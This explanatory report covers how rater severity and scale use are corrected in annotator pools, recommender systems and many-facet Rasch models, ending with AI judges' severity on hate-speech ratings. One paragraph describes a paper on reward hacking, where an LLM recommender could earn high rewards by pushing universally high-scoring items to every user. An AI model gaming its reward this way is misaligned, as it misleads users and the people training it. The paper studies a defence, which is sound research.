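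*When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a 2026 conference paper, examines this kind of category-specific severity with a simulation and real essay ratings. It reports that such differences affected pass–fail decisions and that ignoring them also biased the estimates of overall severity. *Reliability of AI Agents* similarly found that differences in severity depended on the type of question. Its reviewers differed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on events, such as whether the video froze. A reviewer could be stricter than colleagues on graded questions and more lenient in flagging deal-breakers, so adding one number to all of that reviewer's ratings wouldn't correct both.

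### Changing who is in the pool

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed the PluriHarms ratings to see whether the choice of annotators affects which prompts count as harmful. They measured each annotator's consistency by dividing the variance of the annotator's scores within each theme, such as privacy, by the variance of random sets of the same annotator's scores. When they split the annotators at the median ratio, the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

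Next they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. Compared with draws from all the annotators, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the majority label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped it for 11. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6 per cent of majority labels, but that figure seems to add the two sets of flips together (28 of 150). If so, filtering out the inconsistent half flips only 17 labels, or about 11 per cent.

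The labels depended on which annotators were in the pool. If half the annotators tend to rate a prompt 57 and the other half 44, the prompt's label depends on which half supplies most of its five votes.

The consistent annotators may have used higher numbers for the same perceived harm, but they may also have perceived more harm, so the result doesn't show that scale use caused the flips. Dividing by each annotator's own variance removes differences in stretch from the consistency measure, and a shift doesn't change the variance. But both stretch and shift can still affect the harm ratings and which of them pass the cut-off at 50.

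It also doesn't show that the filtered labels were better, since there is no true label to check them against. I'm not convinced that a high ratio always indicates a careless annotator. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at many levels of harm, so someone who judged each prompt on its details could get a higher ratio than someone who gave every prompt on a worrying theme a high score.

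### When pooling does no harm

Raw averages are safe for comparing items if each item gets many raters, chosen at random from the same pool. In the example at the start, the worse essay wins 33 per cent of the time with three separate raters for each essay, about 9 per cent with 30, and less than 1 per cent with 100. This improvement depends on adding different people and assigning them at random, so it can't be assumed for app users who choose what to rate. Even a large random pool has its own average shift, which cancels out when we compare two items but not when we compare one item with a fixed pass mark.

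With few raters, it's better to compare systems within each rater's scores. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend having the same rater score every system's translation of a given document, which cancels both the rater's general harshness or leniency and any special strictness about that kind of text. Under a fixed budget, they would collect only one rating per translation so they could cover more documents. They only weakly recommend standardizing each rater's scores, because it helped most in studies that broke their other recommendations.

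An AI judge that scores every essay can likewise be severe without changing the essays' order, though its severity still affects how many pass. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) ranked AI judges instead of essays, by how well their scores matched human scores. Correcting for severity reversed the order of 16 of the 66 pairs of judges, but even the largest reversal was well within what chance could produce. Severity did matter when people used the scores as absolute marks.

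Differences in stretch remain even when the same raters score both items, as Ben's 30-point gap showed. These differences can change which item wins when the raters disagree, but if every rater prefers the same item, it will have the higher raw average whatever their shifts and stretches.

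## How do recommender systems adjust for each user's ratings?

Having the same people rate every item prevents many pooling errors, but a recommender system can't arrange this because its users choose what to rate and rate very little. MovieLens 1M, a research dataset of about a million film ratings, contains ratings for 4.5 per cent of the possible user-film pairs. CiaoDVD, a dataset of DVD ratings, contains ratings for 0.025 per cent of its possible pairs. Designers therefore correct each rating by comparing it with the same user's other ratings. The oldest method uses only the user's average, and later methods use more of the distribution of the user's ratings.

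### Subtracting the user's mean

To predict how much a user will like an item, GroupLens started from that user's mean rating. It then added a weighted average of how far other people's ratings of the item stood above or below their own means:

prediction(u, i) = mean(u) + Σ w(u, v) × [rating(v, i) − mean(v)] / Σ |w(u, v)|

Here u is the user, i is the item, and v is each of the user's neighbours, the people with similar past ratings who have rated the item. The weight w(u, v) measures how similar v's ratings are to u's.

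Nikolakopoulos and colleagues give an example in which Eric hasn't seen *Titanic*. His neighbours Lucy and Diane, with weights of 0.75 and 0.15, rated it 5 and 3. The weighted average of their raw ratings is 4.67. But Lucy's mean rating is 3.6 and Diane's is 3.75, so Lucy's 5 is 1.4 above her mean and Diane's 3 is 0.75 below hers. Adding the weighted average of these differences to Eric's own mean of 3.5 gives a predicted rating of 3.5 + (0.75 × 1.4 − 0.15 × 0.75) / 0.90 = 4.54.

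Mean-centering removes differences between users' average ratings, whether they arise because some users are more generous or because some have rated better films. It keeps everything else about a user's ratings, including how widely they are spread.

### Dividing by the user's spread

A z-score also corrects for stretch, by dividing the centred rating by the standard deviation of the user's ratings:

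z(u, i) = [rating(u, i) − mean(u)] / sd(u)

To make a prediction, the system averages the neighbours' z-scores, multiplies the result by the target user's standard deviation and adds that user's mean. Lucy's ratings are widely spread, with a standard deviation of 1.74, so her 5 is only 0.80 standard deviations above her mean. Diane's standard deviation is 0.83, and her 3 is 0.90 standard deviations below her mean. The prediction for Eric falls from 4.54 to 4.08. Z-scores keep the shape of each user's distribution, including any skew.

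In 2002, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl compared raw ratings, mean-centering and z-scores in 404 variants of the neighbourhood algorithm, using ratings from 943 MovieLens users. Mean-centering predicted ratings significantly better than raw ratings did. Z-scores did slightly better still, but the difference wasn't significant, and the researchers recommended mean-centering. They also tested a simpler prediction that averages everybody's ratings of a film and ignores similarity between users. Its typical error was 0.835 stars with raw ratings, 0.790 with z-scores and 0.784 with mean-centering. *Flatter is better* (Mansoury, Burke and Mobasher, 2019) cites a 1999 paper by Herlocker and others in which mean-centering also came out slightly ahead of z-scores. So neither correction is consistently better, and the difference between them looks small on a five-point scale.

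Nikolakopoulos and colleagues report that a later analysis favoured z-scores more clearly. They expect dividing by the spread to help most on scales with many points, but warn that it makes predictions outside the scale more likely.

Some of the improvement that Herlocker and colleagues found would not change what a system recommends. Starting from Eric's own mean makes predictions for him more accurate, but it adds the same amount to each one, so his films stay in the same order. Only the corrections to Lucy's and Diane's ratings can change that order.

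### Bias terms in matrix factorization

Matrix factorization, which became popular in the 2000s, describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers called traits. One trait might turn out to separate action films from dramas. The system multiplies the user's traits by the item's and adds up the products, so a match between the two raises the predicted rating. Designers usually include a bias term for the user and another for the item:

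prediction(u, i) = μ + b(u) + b(i) + Σ p(u, k) × q(i, k)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b(u) is the user's shift, b(i) is how far above or below average the item tends to score, and p and q are the traits.

The term b(u) serves much the same purpose as subtracting the user's mean, but the system estimates it together with the item terms. Suppose the overall average is 3.5, and a user has rated only two films, both of which average 4.5 among other users. If the user gives them a 4 and a 5, mean-centering treats the user as one star more generous than average. A joint fit can attribute the high ratings to the films and leave b(u) near zero. Most systems also shrink b(u) towards zero when a user has few ratings.

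The bias term doesn't correct for stretch, but the traits partly can. Stern, Herbrich and Graepel (2009) point out in *Matchbox* that the predicted rating grows with the length of the user's trait vector. A user who often gives both 1s and 5s can therefore get a longer vector than one with the same tastes who stays between 2 and 4. But the longer vector stretches only the part of the prediction that comes from matching traits, and the item's bias term has the same effect on both users.

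### Percentiles within the user's own ratings

Mansoury and colleagues propose replacing each rating with its position among the same user's ratings. They sort the user's n ratings from lowest to highest and calculate

percentile = 100 × position / (n + 1).

In their example, Alice has given the ratings 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, and Bob has given 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5. Both rate a new purchase 4, but Alice is delighted with it and Bob is only partly satisfied. Alice's 4 is eighth in her list of nine, which puts it at the 80th percentile, while Bob's last 4 is fifth in his list, at the 50th.

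Since Bob has three 4s, the formula needs a rule for ties. Mansoury and colleagues tried the first, middle and last positions, and used the last in the example. The table compares all three with the earlier corrections.

| Method | Alice's 4 | Bob's 4 | Alice's 5 | Bob's 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean-centred | +1.33 | −0.22 | +2.33 | +0.78 |
| Z-score | +1.07 | −0.28 | +1.87 | +0.99 |
| Percentile, last position | 80 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
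| Percentile, middle position | 80 | 40 | 90 | 75 |
| Percentile, first position | 80 | 30 | 90 | 60 |

All of these methods give the two 4s different values. They differ more when we use one person's ratings to predict the other's. Suppose Alice gives a film 5 and is Bob's only neighbour. Mean-centering predicts that Bob will give it 6.56, and z-scores predict 5.69, both off the scale. The percentile method predicts 5, because the last-position percentile of Alice's 5 is 90 and the rating at Bob's 90th percentile is 5.

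Percentiles are the most direct way to make rarer ratings count as stronger, provided the tie rule allows it. Ana calls 2 essays in 100 "excellent", and Ben calls 40 in 100 "excellent". The first-position rule puts her "excellent" at the 98th percentile and his at the 60th. The last-position rule puts both at the 99th, because the top category always ends at the top of the list however many ratings it holds. The last-position rule does distinguish rare from common ratings at the bottom of the scale, where the first-position rule doesn't. The middle-position rule distinguishes them at both ends.

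Unlike surprisal, percentiles also depend on the order of the categories. A rare "fair" from the middle of Ana's scale gets a percentile of about 50, so the system won't treat it as strong praise.

Percentiles remove shift, stretch and most of the shape of the user's distribution. They keep only the order of the ratings and the number of ratings in each tie, so the distances between ratings are lost. If Ana became so strict that she called 1 essay in 1,000 "excellent", the word's surprisal would rise from 5.64 to 9.97 bits, but its first-position percentile would rise only from 98 to 99.9. In the normal model with exact perception, that 1.9-point rise reflects a change in her threshold about twenty times as large as a 1.9-point rise from the 50th percentile would.

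### Whether percentiles improve recommendations

Mansoury and colleagues tested percentiles on MovieLens 1M, CiaoDVD, the film dataset FilmTrust and the book dataset BookCrossing. They gave raw ratings, z-scores and percentiles to two matrix factorization algorithms, BiasedMF and SVD++, which both already include user bias terms. Each algorithm recommended ten items to every user. The researchers scored the lists with nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when the items a user likes appear nearer the top.

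They report that using percentiles produced average gains ranging from 7 per cent on MovieLens with SVD++ to 268 per cent on FilmTrust with BiasedMF. Each figure is the average of the gain over raw ratings and the gain over z-scores. The table shows the two baselines separately and averages the scores across the three tie rules.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Raw | Z-score | Percentile | Gain over raw |
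|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MovieLens | BiasedMF | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.154 | 33% |
| MovieLens | SVD++ | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.154 | 6% |
| FilmTrust | BiasedMF | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.311 | 299% |
| FilmTrust | SVD++ | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 97% |
| CiaoDVD | BiasedMF | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 18% |
| CiaoDVD | SVD++ | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 115% |
| BookCrossing | BiasedMF | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 48% |
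| BookCrossing | SVD++ | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 19% |

The choice of baseline matters most on CiaoDVD. The reported gain there with BiasedMF is 182 per cent, mostly because z-scores did very poorly. The gain over raw ratings is 18 per cent, and the last-position rule did worse than raw ratings.

Most of the scores are also very low. On BookCrossing, percentiles raised nDCG by 48 per cent, but only from 0.009 to 0.013, so the lists were poor with or without them. Only FilmTrust with BiasedMF showed a large absolute gain.

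Z-scores did worse than raw ratings in three of the eight comparisons, better in three and the same in two. This is weaker support for raw ratings than the paper suggests when it says they did better "in most cases". These results don't contradict those of Herlocker and colleagues, who used a different kind of algorithm and measured the error in predicted stars. For user-based neighbourhood algorithms, the kind Herlocker's group studied, Mansoury and colleagues found that raw ratings, z-scores and percentiles all gave the same results.

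Mansoury and colleagues attribute the gains to a flatter distribution of ratings. Most people rate mainly things they expected to like, so ratings cluster at the top of the scale. Percentiles spread them out, and a flat distribution has the highest entropy. In their data, flatter inputs were associated with better recommendations, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.96 in absolute value. But each correlation compares only five inputs, three of which are versions of the percentile method, so it can't show that flatness caused the improvement. Larger numbers could also have contributed, since percentiles run up to 100 while raw ratings stop at 4, 5 or 10, and factorization algorithms can be sensitive to the scale of their inputs. A test with raw ratings stretched to the same range would have helped to rule this out.

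Converting ratings to percentiles doesn't affect algorithms that use only the order of each user's ratings, because it doesn't change that order. In *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury (2021) later applied a rating transformation to a different problem, recommenders' tendency to show popular items too often.

### Users who give everything the same rating

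More than half of the users in CiaoDVD have given the same rating to everything they rated, and nearly 40 per cent have given only 5s. This is less surprising given that the average user has rated only about four DVDs.

Every correction described so far that relies only on a user's own ratings fails for these users. Their centred ratings are all zero. Their z-scores are undefined because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is zero. This may be why z-scores did so badly with BiasedMF on CiaoDVD. Their percentiles depend entirely on the tie rule and the number of ratings. Someone who has given three 5s gets a percentile of 25 for each under the first-position rule and 75 under the last-position rule, and so does someone who has given three 3s.

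Mansoury and colleagues address this with a smoothed percentile. They add k artificial ratings at every point on the scale before ranking the ratings, then remove them afterwards. With k = 2 on a five-point scale, the user with three 3s temporarily has 13 ratings. The last 3 is ninth in the list, so its percentile is 100 × 9 / 14 = 64. For the user with three 5s, the last 5 is thirteenth, so its percentile is 93. The ten artificial ratings change the percentiles a lot for a user with three real ratings, but very little for one with 500.

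Smoothing in effect treats a user's ratings as meaning roughly what the scale implies until there is enough evidence to interpret them differently. It doesn't show whether the user with three 5s is generous or bought three excellent DVDs.

On CiaoDVD, where smoothing was most needed, it raised the average score from 0.022 to 0.027 with BiasedMF but lowered it from 0.019 to 0.018 with SVD++. It helped more on FilmTrust with BiasedMF, and it improved both results on MovieLens, even though that dataset has no users with identical ratings. Mansoury and colleagues suggest that most of the affected CiaoDVD users had rated too few items for any transformation to help.

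### Separate thresholds for each user

Ordinal models treat ratings as ordered categories instead of numbers, so they don't assume that the step from 1 to 2 stars is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Matchbox, a Microsoft system that Stern and colleagues presented in 2009, first estimates how much an item is worth to a user from bias terms and traits. It then compares this value with the user's own thresholds:

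user u gives rating a if t(u, a − 1) < value(u, i) + noise ≤ t(u, a)

A five-star scale needs four thresholds for each user, one between each pair of adjacent ratings. Matchbox also allows some random error in where each threshold lies.

This is the model used for Ana and Ben at the start of the report, with taste added. It removes shift and stretch, along with differences that affect only one category, such as a reluctance to give 5s. Unlike percentiles, it doesn't require users to have rated equally good items, because it estimates thresholds and item values together. Its predictions also stay on the scale, because every value falls into one of the categories.

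Stern and colleagues let each user's thresholds change over time. The system's uncertainty about these thresholds grows slightly each day, so recent ratings count for more. They give the example of a user who becomes more likely to give a high rating after already giving several.

The researchers write that personal thresholds "appear to help enormously" in their tests on MovieLens. A version that used only personal thresholds, bias terms and information such as age and film genre, with no taste traits, predicted ratings more accurately than the best earlier result they compared it with. They explain this with the ratings of four randomly chosen users, who each relied on only a few points of the scale. One never gave a 5, while two others gave 5 more often than any other rating.

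Knowing a user's rating habits evidently helps a lot in predicting the number they will click. It helps less in choosing what to recommend, because a user's thresholds can't change which of two items has the higher value for that user. Thresholds help the ranking only indirectly, by improving the estimates of those values. The comparison also slightly favored the model with thresholds, because Stern and colleagues used the median prediction for that model and the mean for the other, and the median is the better choice for the error measure they used.

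Koren and Sill (2011), in *OrdRec*, developed another ordinal model, which predicts how likely a user is to give each possible rating. It can therefore distinguish a film that a user will almost certainly give a 3 from one that the user will either love or hate, even if both have an expected rating of 3. Koren and Sill use the predicted distribution to estimate how much confidence to place in each prediction. A short version of the paper, *Collaborative Filtering on Ordinal User Feedback*, explains that the model can work on top of most existing algorithms and reports tests on ratings from Netflix and Yahoo! Music.

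### When different thresholds help

Differences between users' thresholds, treated so far as a nuisance to remove, can also be useful. If Ana and Ben perceive essays exactly and agree on their order, but Ana's labels separate the best 2 essays in 100 from the rest and Ben's separate the best 40, then together their labels sort the essays into groups of 2, 38 and 60. If both had Ana's threshold, Ben's labels would add nothing.

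*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) analyzes the limits of this approach. In its model, all users agree on the order of the items, and each gives a "like" to everything above a personal threshold. The system can tell which of two items is better only if some user's threshold falls between them. If it doesn't know the thresholds in advance, it needs a number of users that grows with n² to rank n items almost perfectly. If users instead say which of two items is better, the number of questions grows only with n log n. For 100 items, n² is 10,000 and n log₂ n is about 660, though these figures illustrate growth rates and aren't exact counts. The result assumes that users make no errors, so the faster growth comes entirely from the coarse ratings.

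A platform could avoid the search for suitable users by assigning the thresholds itself. *Two is better than one* (2026) studies yes-or-no ratings in which the platform can tell users what should count as a "yes". Replacing a single shared scale with two, each given to half the users, can always rank items at least as well. The ranking strictly improves unless the original scale already had a sharp cut-off or ignored quality. If every user can have a separate scale, the best arrangement gives each a sharp cut-off at a different level. The platform would have to record each user's scale, since raw counts of "yes" would be misleading whenever items reached different mixes of users.

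### Normalization in current systems

Many current systems learn from clicks, plays and purchases instead of star ratings. In this data, a user who clicks on everything is the equivalent of a generous rater. Some algorithms avoid the problem by learning only from comparisons within each user's record, such as between something the user played and something they didn't. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues make a similar point about ratings: a user who prefers one item to another will rate it higher, whatever scale they use.

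Other systems still normalize explicitly. *Deviance-style normalization for jointly overdispersed counts* (2026) names two treatments of interaction counts as dominant in deployed systems. One takes the logarithm of 1 plus the count. This dampens large counts but applies the same curve to everyone, so it doesn't adjust for the user's habits. The other, called TF-IDF, does:

weight(u, j) = (count(u, j) / total(u)) × log(n / users(j))

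Here total(u) is the user's total number of interactions, n is the number of users, and users(j) is the number who have interacted with item j. If one listener plays a song 10 times out of 20 and another plays it 10 times out of 1,000, the first factor is 0.5 for the first listener and 0.01 for the second. The second factor is the surprisal of finding the item in a randomly chosen user's history. TF-IDF therefore corrects for the user's own habits and gives extra weight to items that few people choose.

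*Deviance-style normalization* proposes replacing this rule of thumb with a statistical model in which each user spreads a limited budget of interactions over the items. Explicit normalization is also still used in linear autoencoders, recommenders that predict a user's interactions from a weighted sum of their past ones. *Discovering Topics from Linear Autoencoders* (2026) and its closest predecessor both normalize by user and item, and the 2026 paper presents a user normalization that needs no tuning.

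When a large language model makes the recommendations, the correction may apply to items instead of users. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) studies a language model that learns from the scores a conventional recommender gives its suggestions. Some items score well for almost any user, so the model could earn high rewards by suggesting them to everyone. The paper proposes subtracting each item's average score across a sample of users. Another version also divides by the spread of the item's scores, explicitly following the z-scores of older recommenders. Subtracting each user's average score would not help, because it would lower the rewards for all items equally for that user and leave the same item on top.

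## How do testing researchers estimate a rater's severity and use of the scale?

Testing researchers mostly estimate an examiner's habits with item response theory. This is a family of models that predict each response from the person's ability, which nobody can observe directly, and from properties of the test, such as a question's difficulty.

The simplest of these is the Rasch model for questions with right and wrong answers. It subtracts the question's difficulty from the person's ability and treats the result as the log-odds of a right answer. The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. If ability and difficulty are equal, the log-odds are 0 and the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Log-odds are measured in logits, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

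### Adding the rater

An essay's mark also depends on who reads it. The many-facet Rasch model therefore adds the rater to the equation, along with the steps between the categories of the scale:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold(k)

P(k) is the probability that the rater chooses category k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the category below it. Quality describes the essay (or its writer, if each writer produces several), difficulty describes the question or marking criterion, and severity describes the rater. The threshold applies to the step between the two categories, and all raters share it in this basic version.

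A scale with only two categories, "yes" and "no", has a single threshold. Suppose an essay has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. Ben is lenient, with a severity of −1, so his log-odds of saying "yes" are 1 − (−1) = 2. His odds are therefore e², or 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88 per cent. Ana's severity is +1, so her log-odds are 0 and she says "yes" 50 per cent of the time.

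The two reviewers are always 2 logits apart, but the gap in percentage points depends on the essay. For an essay with a quality of 3, Ben says "yes" 98 per cent of the time and Ana 88 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 38 points to 10. It should shrink, since even a strict reviewer will accept an outstanding essay. A correction that adds the same number of points to all of Ana's ratings can't reproduce this narrowing.

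### How disagreements reveal severity

Nobody knows the essays' quality in advance, so the researcher has to estimate quality and severity from the same ratings. This is possible because of a convenient property of the equation. Suppose Ana and Ben read the same essay, and neither knows what the other said. Compare the probability that only Ben says "yes" with the probability that only Ana does:

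P(only Ben) / P(only Ana) = e^(quality − Ben's severity) / e^(quality − Ana's severity) = e^(Ana's severity − Ben's severity)

The essay's quality cancels out, so the ratio is the same for good and bad essays. If Ben alone says "yes" to 37 of 100 shared essays and Ana alone to 5, the ratio is 7.4. Its natural logarithm, 2, estimates the difference in their severity in logits, without anyone having to decide which essays were good. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 42 disagreements, which give a standard error of about 0.5 logits.

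Real programs estimate every quality, difficulty, severity and threshold at once, usually by finding the values that make the observed ratings most likely. Any two raters must have rated some of the same items, or be linked by a chain of raters in which each shares items with the next. The program then corrects the candidates' results for the raters' severity. Winsteps explains that the program Facets does this automatically.

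### Giving raters their own thresholds

Severity moves all of a rater's thresholds by the same amount, so it can't represent a rater who is reluctant only to give "excellent". A second version of the model therefore replaces threshold(k) with threshold(rater, k), which gives each rater their own set of thresholds.

On a five-category scale, this means estimating four numbers for each rater, the severity and three thresholds, instead of the severity alone. The fourth threshold follows from the other three because a rater's thresholds must average 0. Some of these estimates can rest on very little data. If Ana has called only two essays "excellent", her threshold for that category depends heavily on those two.

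A threshold in these models is the point at which two neighbouring categories are equally likely. Unlike the thresholds that recommenders such as Matchbox estimate for each user, these don't have to be in order. Suppose a three-category scale has a threshold of 1 between the bottom and middle categories and −1 between the middle and top. An item with a quality of 0 then has a 42 per cent chance of the bottom category, 16 per cent of the middle and 42 per cent of the top. The middle category isn't the most likely at any level of quality. Rasch researchers call such thresholds disordered and often respond by merging categories.

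### Avoiding or favouring the extremes

Many raters differ mainly in how willing they are to use the ends of the scale. Jin and Eckes, in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, use a model that represents this with one extra number per rater, a weight that multiplies the shared thresholds:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = quality − difficulty − severity − weight × threshold(k)

Suppose the thresholds into "fair", "good" and "excellent" are −1, 0 and 1, and an essay has a quality of 1.5. With difficulty and severity at 0, a rater with a weight of 1 calls it "excellent" 57 per cent of the time. A weight of 2 moves the thresholds to −2, 0 and 2 and lowers the probability to 33 per cent. A weight of 0.5 moves them to −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and raises it to 68 per cent. The same percentages apply to "poor" for an essay with a quality of −1.5, so the weight affects both ends of the scale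 equally. A single weight requires fewer estimates than a full set of personal thresholds, but it can't describe a rater who avoids only the top category.

Jin and Eckes simulated 25 raters with known weights to see how well simpler statistics tracked those weights. One statistic was the spread of a rater's estimated personal thresholds, which is large for someone who avoids extremes. Its correlation with the true weights averaged 0.83 when each rater gave 80 ratings and 0.98 when each gave 320.

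Infit, a more popular statistic, turned out to be misleading. It measures how far a rater's scores stray from those the basic model predicts, and its expected value is 1. According to Winsteps, raters who overuse the middle of the scale are usually too predictable, so their infit is noticeably below 1. Jin and Eckes found that this holds only when the marking criteria are about equally difficult. If some are much harder than others, a rater who gives middling scores on all of them is too harsh on the easy ones and too generous on the hard ones, and so looks erratic. As the differences in difficulty grew, the average infit of the simulated rater who most favoured the middle rose from 0.90 to 1.45. The standard deviation of each rater's raw scores was a better guide, but every simulated rater marked a similar mix of candidates, which real examiners may not.

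### Consistency

Some raters are also more erratic than others. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, combine personal thresholds with a number for the rater's consistency, which multiplies everything else:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = consistency × [quality − difficulty − severity − threshold(rater, k)]

(The full model has a similar multiplier for each task.) A highly consistent rater switches from nearly always saying "no" to nearly always saying "yes" over a narrow range of quality. If a rater's consistency is close to 0, quality hardly affects the rating.

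The numbers that each model needs for every rater on a five-category scale add up as follows.

| Model | Numbers per rater | Habits it can represent |
|---|---:|---|
| Shared thresholds | 1 | Severity |
| Shared thresholds with a weight | 2 | Severity, avoiding or favouring both extremes |
| Personal thresholds | 4 | Severity, any preference among categories |
| Personal thresholds and consistency | 5 | All of these, and how erratic the rater is |

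A fairly small sample of ratings can show how strict a rater is, but estimating their thresholds and consistency takes far more. Uto and Ueno simulated ratings from their own model and tried to recover the true values. When five raters each gave 90 ratings, the typical error was 0.09 for severity, 0.34 for thresholds and 0.39 for consistency. With 500 ratings each, these errors were 0.08, 0.18 and 0.13. Errors would probably be larger with real data, since the simulated raters followed the model exactly.

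Uto and Ueno also asked ten students to mark essays in prescribed ways. The model estimated that the two told to be strict were severe and the one told to be generous was lenient. The researchers expected three students who had at most 15 seconds to read each essay to be erratic, but these three had higher consistency scores than most of the ordinary student markers. Perhaps 15 seconds is enough to see what other students see in an essay, or perhaps everyone responds to something superficial, such as neatness or length. The model measures how well a rater's scores fit the pattern in everyone's scores, which isn't quite the same as how carefully the rater reads.

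### Which items a rating tells you most about

These models also show which items a rater can judge best. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which here reflects how well a rater's response distinguishes between items of slightly different quality.

Let p be the probability that a rater says "yes". In the basic model, a small increase in quality changes the log-probability of a "yes" at a rate of 1 − p, and that of a "no" at a rate of −p. Fisher information is the average of the squares of these rates, weighted by how often each answer occurs:

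information = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. A yes-or-no rating therefore gives the most information about items close to the rater's threshold, where yes and no are about equally likely. The table uses the severities from the earlier example.

| Essay's quality | Information from Ben (severity −1) | Information from Ana (severity +1) |
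|---:|---:|---:|
| −3 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| −1 | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.105 |

The standard error of an estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To measure an essay with a quality of 3 with a standard error of 0.5 logits, we would need about 38 ratings from raters as strict as Ana or about 226 from raters as lenient as Ben. For an essay with a quality of −3, the two numbers swap. An editor choosing a winner from ten finalists should therefore ask Ana, while an editor screening out hopeless submissions should ask Ben.

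This helps explain why Ana's rare "excellent" can be strong evidence even though her ratings carry little information on average. Few essays in an ordinary pile come near her threshold, but many on a shortlist do, so almost every rating she gives to shortlisted essays is useful.

On longer scales, the information in the basic model equals the variance the model predicts for the item's rating. A rater who mostly uses the middle categories gives ratings that vary less, so each one is less informative. For a middling essay on the four-category scale above, the information is 1.01 with a weight of 0.5, 0.79 with a weight of 1 and 0.49 with a weight of 2.

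Consistency matters even more, because the information in a verdict grows with the square of the rater's consistency. Among the 34 students who marked one another's essays for Uto and Ueno, estimated consistency ranged from 0.46 to 1.76. If those estimates are right, a yes-or-no verdict from the most consistent student would carry almost 15 times as much information as one from the least consistent, with each measured at that student's own threshold.

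### Should the model stay simple?

Despite such large differences, Rasch researchers leave consistency out on principle. Their reason relates to the way quality cancelled out when we compared Ana and Ben.

Suppose both reviewers have a severity of 0, but Ana's consistency is 2 and Ben's is 0.5. Ana says "yes" to 88 per cent of essays with a quality of 1 and 12 per cent of those with a quality of −1. Ben says "yes" to 62 and 38 per cent. Ana is more generous with good essays and harsher with weak ones, so neither reviewer is stricter on all essays. Quality no longer cancels when we compare the reviewers, so the result depends on which essays they read.

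*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes the principle of invariance, which is that a measuring instrument should work the same way whichever raters, items and objects are involved. Rasch researchers choose a model that guarantees this and require the data to fit it. If a rater doesn't fit, they treat that as information about the rater or the scale instead of adding a parameter to accommodate it. Personal thresholds are less objectionable because they preserve the cancellation within each step of the scale. Winsteps, which uses them as a diagnostic, also recommends looking for raters who are unusually harsh on particular items or groups of people. It suggests that such a bias may need to reach half a score point before it matters.

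Uto and Ueno acknowledge that simpler models also have a statistical benefit. Every extra parameter leaves less data for estimating the others, so a flexible model estimates candidates' ability more accurately only if it removes more error than it adds. In their simulations, when a fifth of the raters overused certain categories, the model with personal thresholds alone had a typical error of 0.125 in candidates' ability, slightly lower than the full model's 0.129. But when three-fifths of the raters both overused categories and gave half their ratings at random, the full model's error was 0.211, compared with 0.291 for the simpler model.

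They found a gain with the real student ratings too. They repeatedly drew five ratings for each student, estimated everyone's ability, and checked how well the estimates from different draws agreed. The average correlation was 0.597 for plain averages, 0.617 with personal thresholds and 0.651 for the full model. With ten ratings, the correlations were 0.723, 0.764 and 0.774, so in that case most of the improvement over plain averages came without the consistency parameter.

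This test favors the flexible model more than it appears to, because the researchers estimated each rater's habits from the complete data, including the ratings they then hid, and a model with more parameters can benefit more from that. They also left out the version with shared thresholds, so the results can't show how much the extra parameters add to the simplest Rasch correction. Agreement among the estimates also doesn't establish that they are accurate.

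The better choice probably depends on what the researcher can do about a bad rater. A simple model makes misfitting examiners easy to spot, which suits an examining board that can retrain them or have the scripts marked again. Someone analysing finished ratings from untrained students can do neither, so giving erratic raters less weight may be the best option.

### When ratings aren't independent

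All the versions so far treat every rating as independent evidence once the model has accounted for quality, difficulty and the rater's habits. Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items* that this assumption fails when several people rate the same response to estimate a student's ability.

Suppose a student writes one essay on an unusually good day, and ten raters mark it. The same luck will affect all ten ratings. If luck and rater error each have a variance of 1, a model that treats the ratings as independent will calculate the variance of their average as 2/10 = 0.2. The true variance is 1 + 1/10 = 1.1, because adding raters reduces only the rater error. The model therefore makes the student's result look much more certain than it is.

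Hierarchical rater models add an "ideal rating" for each response, and the actual ratings scatter around it. This gives the models many more unknowns to estimate. Uto and Ueno reject these models because the number of ideal ratings grows with every student and task, which leaves less data for each estimate. Molenaar and colleagues are more concerned that computation can become slow or even impossible with many items, so they propose a version that standard software can fit more quickly.

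### How severe are AI judges?

AI judges suit these methods because a researcher can have every judge rate every item. Sachdeva and Boudol applied the methods to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten questions. The questions range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Higher ratings mean more hateful, so a "severe" rater here is reluctant to call a comment hateful.

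They gave nine AI models 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human annotations, and placed the models on the scale already estimated from people's ratings. All nine were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. GPT-5.4 came closest, at −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest away, at −1.27. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring categories are 3.6 times those of a rater whose severity is 0, and GPT-5.4's are 1.2 times those of the same rater.

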